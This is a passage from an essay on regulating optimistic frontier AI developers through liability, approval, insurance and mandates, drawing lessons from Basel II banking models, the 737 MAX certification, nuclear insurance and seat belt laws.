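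These results match the slack and binding rules in the invented example, but Shavell's figures also count against relying on a standard alone. In all three cases, including the one where parties are too optimistic, a minimum standard without liability does worse than liability without a standard. Liability still makes parties that know they are especially dangerous take extra care, and a legislature that replaced liability with a mandate would lose that effect.

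Under the same formula, a modest cut in care can make accidents much more likely. A party that would cause $55,000 of harm in an accident should spend about $86 on care, which lowers its chance of an accident to about 1 in 5,500. If it faces full liability but judges the expected harm at a fifth of its true level, it spends about $70, and its chance of an accident is about 1 in 1,100. Spending less than a fifth below the right amount therefore makes an accident five times as likely. These proportions depend on Shavell's assumption that each extra dollar of care reduces the risk by a constant percentage, which may not hold for AI testing. Still, they suggest that a regulator who compares safety budgets could miss a serious shortfall in care.

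Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: differences in knowledge, the chance that parties could not pay, the chance that nobody would sue them, and administrative costs. In Shavell's numerical example, the case for a higher standard depends on the regulator knowing the risk better than the parties do, at least in one respect. He justifies this by arguing that some information is too technical or complex to convey. This reasoning is harder to apply to frontier AI because the developer will often be the one that holds such information. However, a regulator that sees several developers' results could know something about the risk that none of them knows individually.

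### How negligence treats an optimist

The compliance condition assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take the care the law required. An optimistic developer may take the precaution under one rule but not the other. Eric Posner's *Probability Errors* (2004) considers how mistaken probabilities affect tort and contract law.

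If courts would regard the $40 million practice as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it pays nothing for an accident that happens anyway, while one that skips it bears the whole 3 per cent chance of paying $10 billion. Compliance then saves $300 million in expected liability, rather than $100 million. The developer with a b of 0.2 puts the saving at $60 million and adopts the practice without any threat of a fine. It would refuse only if its b were below about 0.13. Shavell notes a similar effect in his model, where a party subject to a negligence rule may take exactly the right amount of care even though it might escape a lawsuit, provided its assets and the chance of a suit are high enough.

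This advantage can disappear, depending on how courts treat causation. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, a legal reference site, describes a separate rule under which a careless party pays only for harm that the required care would have prevented. The practice in the example would prevent only one in three accidents. If the court could identify those accidents and limit damages to them, the saving would return to $100 million, or $20 million by the developer's estimate. According to the entry, it is hard to say how often courts use each approach.

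Courts also make mistakes. FindLaw's entry explains that a firm making a yes-or-no choice has less reason to comply if courts sometimes punish careful firms or excuse careless ones. If courts made each mistake a fifth of the time, the optimistic developer's expected saving would fall from $60 million to $40 million, which equals the cost of the practice. Error rates of that size seem possible for frontier AI, where experts do not yet agree on what counts as adequate testing.

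Some legislators might want to reassure developers by exempting those who follow the safety rules from liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer see a case for this when an activity is so valuable that even careless firms do more good than harm, because court errors would otherwise discourage some safe and useful firms from operating. Where careless firms do more harm than good, Schwartzstein and Shleifer recommend reducing damages for firms that comply, but not eliminating them. Their example is a company planning a nuclear power station, with a court that can tell without error whether the company took the required precautions.

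A full exemption becomes much riskier if a nominal version of the practice can pass for the real one. In the invented example under strict liability, the exemption would be worth $60 million to the optimistic developer, which could get it with either version. Liability would no longer give the developer any reason to prefer the version that works, so the expected penalty needed to deter the nominal version would rise from $18 million to $38 million, the full difference in cost between the two versions.

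### A model of optimistic AI developers

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build optimism into an economic model of AI regulation. The model has one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or only to a limited group of users, which the economists call beta testing. The test may reveal how much harm the system does, and is more likely to do so with a larger group. In the second, the developer releases the system widely or withdraws it.

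The system is useful to the people who buy it but can harm everyone else, for example by making fraud easier. Buyers will pay less if they expect the system to harm them. The developer ignores the harm to the rest of the population, or at most counts the harm it would itself suffer as a member of society. It therefore has two reasons to release a harmful system: other people bear most of the harm, and it expects less harm than society does.

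The economists assume that an optimistic developer's estimate of the harm is no higher than society's. They also assume that, before a test, the developer expects the results to leave society no more worried than society itself expects to be. They treat these differences as dogmatic, meaning that the parties don't disagree just because one has information the other lacks. New evidence can change both estimates without making them equal.

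The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm. Suppose first that the government waits to see the damage and bills the developer for all of it. If the developer and society have the same beliefs, the developer expects a bill equal to the harm society expects. Its profit then rises and falls with social welfare, so it chooses the test and release that are best for society without being told what they are.

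With different beliefs, the two come apart. Apart from a constant, Guerreiro and colleagues show that the developer's expected payoff is

social value + (N + χ) × (society's estimate − developer's estimate) × number of users

N is the size of the population, χ is the developer's own exposure to the harm, and the estimates are of the harm per person from each additional user. The second term, the harm that the developer leaves out, grows with the number of users, so optimism matters most for a wide release. If a system brings $100 million in benefits and, by society's estimate, $150 million in harm, a developer whose estimate is a fifth of society's expects to pay $30 million and releases it. This is the same as the first term of the compliance condition, applied to the decision to release.

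The government could instead estimate the expected harm itself and collect a tax for it before release. The developer would then face a definite bill, but the right tax would still depend on the developer's own opinion of the damages. If the developer is itself exposed to the harm, the government has to add something for the part of that exposure the developer underestimates.

A harder problem to correct is that an optimistic developer expects good news from the test, so it overestimates the value of learning more and wants to include too many users. Even if the developer has no exposure of its own, the first-period tax has to include the difference between what the developer expects to gain from the information and what society expects to gain.

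The government cannot see what the developer believes. Asking would not help, because the tax is higher for optimists and every developer would therefore gain by overstating its worry. A single tax rate can at best suit the average developer, which leaves some tests larger than they should be and others smaller.

**Testing and approval.** Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator directly control how widely a system is released. If the uncertainty is low enough, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it limits the first release to a set number of users, looks at the results, and then either approves a wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

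The best size for the test is

κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ, the number of users that would guarantee an informative result. The value of α, between 0 and 1, determines how the chance of such a result changes with the number of users. Λ compares the later benefit that society expects from the information with the net harm of adding one more user now. With invented values of 100 million people, a κ of 1 million, an α of 0.5 and a Λ of 0.01, the test should have 250,000 users. A developer whose optimism doubled its own Λ would want a million.

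The regulator can set that limit without knowing the developer's beliefs. Every developer in the model, whether slightly too optimistic or convinced there is no danger, wants to release the system to more people than the limit allows, so each one stops at the limit. After the test, the regulator makes the second decision using society's estimate. The policy therefore reaches what the model defines as the best outcome without changing the developer's beliefs.

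The economists point out that a tax could achieve the same result as mandatory rules by confiscating a developer's revenue whenever it departed from the right number of users. They also find that an ordinary tax is good enough for the second period, since the government can set it at zero for a beneficial system and at the full price for a harmful one. Either approach works because a developer gains nothing by exceeding the limit, whatever it thinks of the risk. The fixed penalty in the compliance condition works the same way once it is large and likely enough.

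### What the model leaves out

Testing in the model differs from most of the testing that AI safety laws address. A developer in the model runs a larger test by letting in more users, and the result becomes public. It cannot put in half the effort, choose easy questions or hide an unwelcome result. The main danger is therefore that an optimistic developer will test on too many people, or release its system to everyone without a test. In a laboratory test of whether a system can help someone make biological weapons, the danger is more likely to be that the developer puts in too little effort.

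An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), also used the term "beta testing" for red-teaming, in which experts deliberately look for a system's weaknesses. The 2026 version analyzes only beta testing, which suits the mathematics better because a limit on users does not specify how hard experts should look.

The central result is the same in both versions. In the 2025 version, the developer always suffers from the harm as a household would, while the 2026 version also covers a developer that is entirely unaffected. The 2026 version also adds problems besides optimism, including harm that is hard to trace to a particular model, and analyses limited liability when the developer and society agree about the risk. If a developer can lose no more than its revenue, it ignores any damage beyond that amount, so charging for past harm also fails in this case, but combining testing with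 approval still works.

The economists also cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model while it learned more about the risks. They report that people had often thought such a decision implausible. It fits their model, in which a developer that is worried enough limits its own release. A rule requiring some restriction would not have changed Anthropic's decision, although a regulator might have chosen a different limit.

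Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers obey the limits, so their model has no inspectors, fines or breaches. This simplification is reasonable for a public release, which a company can hardly hide from the authorities, but less so for an AI system that only the company's own staff use, or for a condition such as thorough testing before release.

Shavell makes a similar assumption about his minimum standard and says that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. But when developers are optimistic, it could change who complies. If the expected penalty in the invented example is $15 million, developers with a b of 0.25 or more adopt the practice. The most optimistic developers, whose b is below 0.25, do not, although the rule was most needed for them.

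Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that letting firms disregard a mandate and risk a penalty is more efficient than forcing every firm to comply. Regulators sometimes classify a safe firm as risky, and that firm may do better to risk the penalty than to waste money on a useless precaution. But this flexible scheme depends on firms knowing whether they are safe. An optimistic developer would sincerely believe that the regulator had misclassified it, and would also risk the penalty instead of taking the precaution.

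The other important assumption is that society's estimate is the right one to use. The 2026 version explicitly measures welfare by the planner's beliefs, following earlier economic work. "Optimistic" in the model therefore means more optimistic than society, whereas the b in the compliance condition compares the developer's estimate with the true risk. If society is wrong, the model's optimal policy could forbid a useful system or approve a dangerous one.

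In the biology trial with mid-2025 models, the forecast success rate for novices with AI was about five times the actual rate. If a regulator had adopted that forecast as society's estimate, a developer that predicted the result exactly would have looked like an optimist, with a b of about 0.2.

Guerreiro and colleagues accept that the best policy depends on who knows more. They think liability for past harm works well if developers know much more than regulators and disagree with them little, and if courts can trace and measure the damage. Testing and approval become more attractive when the disagreement is large and liability is unreliable.

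## Who estimates the risk: the firm, an approving agency or an insurer

Suppose a law requires strong safeguards for any AI model with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a severe accident, and lets the developer estimate that chance. The true chance for one model is 2 per cent, but a developer with a b of 0.4 estimates it at 0.8 per cent, honestly records that figure and releases the model without the safeguards. The developer has complied with the law, so it owes no fine, however large the fine for a breach.

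A developer escapes a rule like this when its b is below the threshold divided by the true risk, which is 0.5 in the example. If the true risk were 10 per cent, only a developer with a b below 0.1 would escape. Other rules have no threshold and scale the precaution to the developer's risk estimate. If the scaling is proportional, a developer with a b of 0.4 takes 40 per cent of the precaution that legislators intended.

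AI developers' own safety frameworks depend on the developer's judgement in much the same way. Banking and aviation regulators have relied on firms' estimates for longer, and outsiders have been able to compare those estimates with what happened.

### Banks' internal risk models

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other borrowing and partly with its shareholders' money, called capital. Capital absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Governments often rescue failing banks, which gives banks a reason to hold less capital than is good for everyone else, so regulators set a minimum.

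Under the first international agreement on these minimums, Basel I (1988), a bank sorted its assets into a few broad groups with fixed risk weights. An unsecured loan of €100 to a company required €8 of capital whether the company was sound or close to failure. The weaker company paid more interest, so the rule encouraged banks to make riskier loans.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks use their own models. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement. At the median estimate in the German data, 0.38 per cent, a bank needed about €5.19 of capital for an unsecured €100 loan. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands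 of parameters.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked these estimates against actual defaults from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data adopted the new approach, but those banks made about half the loans. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. So for several years, the same bank reported estimates that affected its capital requirement for some loans but not for others.

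The banks predicted that 1.8 per cent of loans would default where their estimates affected capital, and 2.6 per cent did. For loans whose estimates did not affect capital, the same group of banks predicted 2.6 per cent, and 2.2 per cent defaulted. The ratio of predicted to actual defaults, b, was therefore about 0.7 for the first set of loans and 1.2 for the second.

The two sets might have contained different kinds of borrower, so the economists also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default within the year, but only one would need more capital if its estimate was high. That bank's estimate was typically 22 to 29 per cent lower than the other's.

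The banks underestimated risk most for the loans they rated safest. The table divides the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate.

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | b | Capital per €100 unsecured, using the bank's estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0.11 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 per cent | 0.22 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
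| 0.4 to 1.1 per cent | 0.37 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1 per cent | 0.83 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by the banks' estimates puts the accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But such errors would not explain why the banks underestimated defaults in all four groups. Behn and his colleagues calculate that if capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have had to hold another €34.7 billion for the unsecured lending, 76 per cent more than was required.

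### Optimism or gaming

These banks underestimated defaults only where a low estimate saved them money, whereas general optimism would presumably have affected all their loans. The error was also larger where the incentive was stronger. When two banks lent to the same company in the same year under the new approach, the bank with less capital to spare tended to report the lower risk, as did the bank that earned more of its income from lending.

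Interest rates are further evidence of gaming. The banks charged an average of 8.8 per cent on the loans whose estimates affected capital and 7.9 per cent on the others, and the gap remained when the economists compared loans to the same company in the same period. Whoever priced the higher-rate loans seems to have known they were risky. But German banks did not report interest rates to the credit register, so the economists had to infer them, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

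Another, more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank gets the business, and only its estimate enters the records. This fits the finding that the banks' errors were larger on loans made in the year after the reform than on those made the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. But gaming fits it too. When assessing a new borrower, a bank could leave out unfavourable impressions that are hard to document, such as doubts about the company's management. Cutting its risk estimates for existing borrowers would have attracted attention, and the banks made no significant cuts of that kind.

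Behn and colleagues think the banks mostly exploited their discretion, although they do not allege fraud and cannot rule out the winner's curse. Their data are about as good as any on this question, but do not show what anyone at the banks believed. The more useful finding for a regulator may be that a firm's b can depend on the rule. The same banks were slightly too cautious when nothing depended on their estimates. A rule that puts heavier burdens on firms with high risk estimates could turn a careful AI developer into an optimistic one, perhaps without anyone deciding to mislead.

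Supervisors had records of past defaults but were slow to notice the problem. They examined hundreds of models one at a time, so each examination covered few defaults, and they did not see the interest rates. International regulators later agreed on a further package, Basel III, which sets a minimum for banks' default estimates and limits how far a bank's model can reduce its capital below the standard requirement. A bank can still underestimate its risks, but beyond these limits a lower estimate no longer reduces the capital it must hold.

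### The hazard rating of the 737 MAX's flight-control software

Boeing based the 737 MAX on an older airliner and gave it larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. As first delivered, MCAS acted when either of two sensors measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could set it off.

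American aircraft manufacturers classify each potential failure by severity, as "minor", "major", "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines how reliable the equipment has to be and what procedures and training pilots need. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning it would be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work. That rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents.

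Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, and pilots responded. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered nearly all of them before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157.

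The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine aviation authorities outside the United States, found that manufacturers seemed to assume a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to notice a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it just over one degree, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

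The reviewers found no studies that supported the four seconds. A NASA study of working airline pilots had recorded much longer times, even for events the pilots were expecting. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. Boeing was therefore optimistic partly because the FAA was, and replacing Boeing's figure with the FAA's official one would have changed nothing.

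Another assumption made a more serious failure look acceptable. The permitted probability of a "hazardous" MCAS failure was 1 in 10 million. Boeing counted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of flight conditions, so the system itself needed a failure probability of only 1 in 10,000. The reviewers said this was not a standard way of showing compliance.

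### Delegated certification

The FAA has to certify a new airliner before anyone can sell it, but it lets qualified company employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in the organisation that did this work, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Most aviation authorities delegate to some extent, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think delegation was unsafe as long as the authority stayed closely involved.

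The FAA did not stay closely involved with MCAS. Boeing originally designed the software for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. In 2016 Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and the company kept the same ratings. Some documents it gave the FAA still did not describe the software's larger role. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and the important assumptions about pilots remained in Boeing's internal papers. The agency had at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff to approve, but later delegated their approval to Boeing too.

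The rating and the delegation reinforced each other, because the FAA paid less attention to a function that looked like a modest hazard and so was less likely to discover that the rating was wrong. The reviewers believed that direct FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reported that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA were not independent enough. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

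It is hard to say how sincere Boeing's optimism was. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section on "a plan to downplay MCAS", which suggests misreporting, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review describes engineers who concentrated on meeting individual requirements without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them. Each account could be true of different people in a company that size.

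### Approval by an agency

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend, based on their model of AI regulation, that a public agency decide before a system is released. Such an agency could still depend on the developer for evidence about risk. Firms supplied most of the evidence when supervisors approved the German banks' models and when the FAA approved the 737 MAX.

An agency that relies on a firm's data takes on some of the firm's optimism. Suppose the agency averages its own correct estimate with that of a firm whose b is 0.2. If it weights the two equally, the result is 60 per cent of the true risk. If it has little evidence of its own and gives the firm's estimate nine-tenths of the weight, the result is 28 per cent, only slightly above the firm's own 20 per cent.

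To do better, an agency needs evidence that does not come from the firm, or at least a rule about what to assume when there is none. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers justify the pilot response time they assume for each failure, taking into account everything else happening in the cockpit. The FAA could also have assumed that pilots would not respond in time until Boeing proved otherwise. A manufacturer confident in its design would then have had a reason to run realistic tests. Under the same presumption for AI, an agency would treat a new model as dangerous until the developer showed it was not, though this would also delay harmless models.

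An agency's own tests are independent only if the people running them are. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA used a simulator to test how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure before letting the plane fly again. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" those tests, even though they concerned the same assumption about pilots' reactions that had already failed and the whole industry was watching.

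Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could have solved the banking problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would have adapted to those models too. For example, a bank could look for borrowers whose risk the official model underrated. An AI developer could similarly train a model to pass the agency's standard test. An agency therefore has reason to change its tests and keep some secret, which requires staff who understand the AI models nearly as well as their developer does.

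### Compulsory insurance

An insurer has to estimate the risk to set a price, and it loses money if the estimate is too low. For the invented developer with a b of 0.2, a $40 million safety practice would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 3 to 2 per cent. If an insurer judged the risk correctly and charged only the expected loss, full cover would cost $300 million without the practice and $200 million with it. An insured developer would adopt the practice to save $100 million in premiums, even if it thought an accident was impossible.

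But this developer would not choose to buy the insurance, because it puts its expected loss at only $60 million and the premium is $300 million. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout gives this reluctance as one reason to make insurance compulsory for frontier developers.

Insurance can also make firms less careful. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has adopted the practice, it must charge the same premium either way, and a fully covered developer saves nothing by spending the $40 million. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by leaving part of the loss with the customer, inspecting its operations, or refusing cover to firms that don't meet a safety standard. Trout asks when those efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages, and he has found examples of both outcomes. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety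 research. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would all use one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. If several insurers competed, the one that most underestimated a developer's risk could offer the lowest premium, so the selection effect among developers would reappear among their insurers. Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a captive could adopt its owner's estimate.

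In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil objects that current American law generally makes victims prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish or deter. He would make developers strictly liable, with insurance requirements that "scale with potentially dangerous model capabilities", in the words of the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If developers measured those capabilities with their own tests, one that underestimated them could qualify for a smaller policy, much as the German banks qualified for lower capital requirements.

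The two proposals depend on each other. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, warn that insurance probably will not work without liability. A developer that would owe nothing after an accident has no loss to insure, so its premium would not reflect the harm it might cause other people.

### What insurers cannot price or pay

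Car insurers can set premiums from millions of past accidents, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. An insurer would have to rely on expert judgement and on technical evidence, much of it from the developer. It might charge a safe developer far too much because of the uncertainty, or it might accept the developer's own account of the risk. But unlike the supervisors in Germany, the insurer would have its own money at stake.

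Weil accepts that insurance will not cover the largest risks. He would use punitive damages for these, so that after a smaller accident a court could also make the developer pay for the catastrophe its system might have caused. The court would then have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. An Institute for Law & AI commentary calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge", but notes that any programme for reducing AI risk relies at least implicitly on somebody's estimate of that risk. An optimistic developer would also give these damages too little weight, as it does any other liability.

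Insurers limit how much they will pay, which weakens their influence on an optimistic developer. Suppose the hypothetical developer can buy only $500 million of cover. The safety practice now saves it $5 million in premiums. The developer still faces $9.5 billion of uninsured liability, but with a b of 0.2, it thinks the practice would reduce its expected uninsured losses by only $19 million. The total saving of $24 million is less than the practice's $40 million cost, so the developer doesn't adopt it. It would need at least $2.5 billion of cover for the practice to seem worthwhile. Mandating a smaller policy might spread some of the losses without changing what the developer does.

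### Nuclear insurance and peer inspection in the United States

American nuclear power had both problems from the beginning. In the 1950s the industry had almost no accident record, and private insurers together would cover only $60 million of claims per plant. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy that cover, added $500 million of government indemnity and capped liability at the total. The cap made the industry possible, but it also freed operators from paying the full damages of the worst accidents.

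Later amendments replaced most of the government's share with contributions promised by the industry. Each operator now carries $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that, every reactor's owner must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. Together, the insurance and contributions provide about $16 billion.

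In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public claims and related legal costs came to about $71 million, but the clean-up cost around $1 billion, and the owner had only $300 million of property insurance. The industry then set up two organisations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant roughly every two years. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual controlled by the plants' owners, covers damage to the plants and the cost of lost power. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

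This partly makes up for the missing data, because NEIL can base premiums on what experienced operators see at a plant without waiting for accidents. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from insurance or peer inspection.

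In at least one case, peer pressure worked only when the regulator backed it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company's top executives left after INPO took its complaints to the board. Inspectors also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the commission had inspected the plant while the hole was growing.

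NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, covers plant owners' own losses, while a separate pool covers claims by the public. This split matters less for reactors than it would for AI, because a reactor accident that harms the neighbours will usually wreck the plant too. An AI system could do enormous damage to other people and leave its developer's data centres untouched. A mutual for AI would have to cover harm to outsiders, as Trout intends, or it would have little incentive to prevent the accidents that worry legislators most.

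Sharing losses has one advantage when firms are optimistic, because a developer that had to pay for its rivals' accidents would have a reason to inspect those rivals closely and might judge their models more realistically than its own. But nuclear operators began inspecting one another only after Three Mile Island showed them all that a meltdown could happen. If developers all believed a catastrophe was nearly impossible, their mutual insurer could charge low premiums and inspect leniently.

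## Seat belt laws and mandatory surgical checklists

Most drivers think they are safer than other drivers, so seat belt laws are a good test of what a mandate does to people who doubt they need it. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States to compare their driving with the other participants'. At most half of any group can be safer than its median member, but 88 per cent of the Americans thought they were safer than the median driver, and 93 per cent thought they were more skilled. The Swedish figures were 77 and 69 per cent. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the survey with 1,203 Americans, and over 90 per cent of those who placed themselves on a percentile scale said they drove more safely than the median driver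 in their state.

These surveys don't give an optimism factor, because they asked drivers to rank themselves against other drivers, and a driver could feel safer than everyone else and still overestimate the chance of a crash. But people who feel safer than other drivers have less reason to wear a belt, and most Americans didn't wear one before the law required it. In states without a belt law, an average of about 30 per cent of front-seat occupants wore one. A belt takes a few seconds to fasten and cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 45 per cent, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a report by NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

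### How many people buckled up

New York introduced the first American seat belt law in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had passed one. Some states let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), while others let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence (secondary enforcement).

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), compared belt use in states before and after they passed these laws, mostly using counts by observers at intersections who looked into cars. Laws with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and those with primary enforcement by about 22. States that switched from secondary to primary enforcement gained about another 13 points.

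Secondary enforcement is less effective on drivers who think they drive well. They don't expect the police to stop them, so they underestimate their risk of a fine as well as a crash. Similarly, if the authorities examine a developer's testing only after an accident, a developer that underestimates the risk of an accident would also underestimate the risk of a penalty. Under primary enforcement, an officer can stop a driver for a missing belt, however well the person is driving. Drivers' optimism may explain part of the difference between 11 and 22 points, but police with primary powers also have more chances to act, and Cohen and Einav had no data on what drivers expected.

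The size of the fine seemed to matter less. Across all the states, Cohen and Einav found no significant relationship between the amount of the fine and belt use. When the laws took effect, belt use did rise more in Virginia (from 33 to 63 per cent), which they list as having the highest fine, at $100, than in Rhode Island (from 28 to 32 per cent), which gave offenders only a verbal warning. None of the fines was large, so the result is little guide to the effect of a heavy penalty.

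Four states repealed their seat belt laws and then reinstated them within two years. Belt use dropped sharply after the repeals and recovered as soon as the laws returned. The data are thin, but they suggest that many people buckled up because of the law and had not changed their minds about the danger. If so, the law changed the behavior of people who still underestimated the risk, which is what a safety rule would have to do for an AI developer who underestimates the risks of its own systems.

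### How many lives the laws saved

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced Cohen and Einav's results on deaths and extended the data to 2019. Primary laws reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 per cent. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which nearly disappeared under some statistical methods. They found no significant further fall in deaths when states upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement, although a review published by the National Academies had put the typical benefit of an upgrade at 7 to 8 per cent.

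The 5 to 9 per cent fall in deaths is smaller than a simple calculation suggests. If belt use rises from 30 to 52 per cent, and wearing a belt cuts the risk of death by 45 per cent, deaths should fall by about 11 per cent. Cohen and Einav found a similar gap. They estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected more than 5,500.

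Part of the gap exists because the death figures include people in the back seat, whom most of the laws did not cover. Two other explanations matter more for safety rules in general. The people who obeyed might have been the least likely to crash, or they might have driven less carefully once they were wearing a belt.

### Selective recruitment

Researchers call the first possibility selective recruitment, meaning that a law mostly recruits cautious people while the people at greatest risk ignore it. The economist Thomas Dee found strong evidence of this in surveys of American adults from 1985 to 1993. Men, young people and people who drank alcohol were more likely to crash, and the laws raised their belt use significantly less than other people's. Dee also concluded that earlier studies had greatly overestimated how much the laws raised belt use. The corrected estimates explained the modest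 fall in deaths without assuming that belted drivers had become reckless.

In 2024, observers working for NHTSA found that 91.2 per cent of people in front seats wore belts, yet 39.7 per cent of the front-seat occupants killed in daytime were unbelted. Belts save lives, so unbelted people would be overrepresented among the dead even if their crashes were no more frequent or severe than anyone else's, but they would make up only about 15 per cent of deaths. To reach 39.7 per cent, the people who still didn't wear belts must have been in potentially fatal crashes nearly four times as often as belted people. A separate NHTSA analysis of people killed on the roads found lower belt use among drivers with previous crashes or violations and among those with high blood alcohol.

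The compliance condition predicts a similar pattern among developers when the expected penalty is modest. A regulator who looked only at the compliance rate would miss how much of the danger came from the few developers who did not comply.

Optimism is a less certain explanation for why risky drivers ignore belt laws, since they may know they are taking a risk and not care. In Koppel and colleagues' survey, older and more experienced drivers rated themselves higher than younger ones did, so the young people who responded least to the laws in Dee's data probably did not rate their own driving highest. They could still have overestimated themselves the most, because American drivers aged 16 to 19 have fatal crashes about four times as often as those aged 25 to 69.

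*The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Laws on Seatbelt Use, Motor Vehicle Fatalities* (Carpenter and Stehr, 2007) found the opposite of selective recruitment among high school students between 1991 and 2005. Belt laws, especially those with primary enforcement, had larger effects on students who drank or who drove after drinking, and primary laws reduced deaths among young people by about 8 per cent. Students reported their own belt use when riding in someone else's car, and they might have exaggerated it once a law made going without a belt less acceptable. But the National Academies review also found that later upgrades to primary enforcement had reached young men, drinking drivers and people in pickup trucks. Most of the law changes that Carpenter and Stehr studied were upgrades too, whereas Dee's surveys covered the years when states were passing their first laws. Stricter enforcement may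 therefore reach people whom a weaker law does not.

Cohen and Einav tested one consequence of selective recruitment. If the most dangerous drivers are the last to buckle up, raising belt use from 80 to 90 per cent should save more lives than raising it from 20 to 30 per cent. They found no sign of this, but their data ended in 1997, when few states had reached such high belt use.

### Do protected drivers take more risks?

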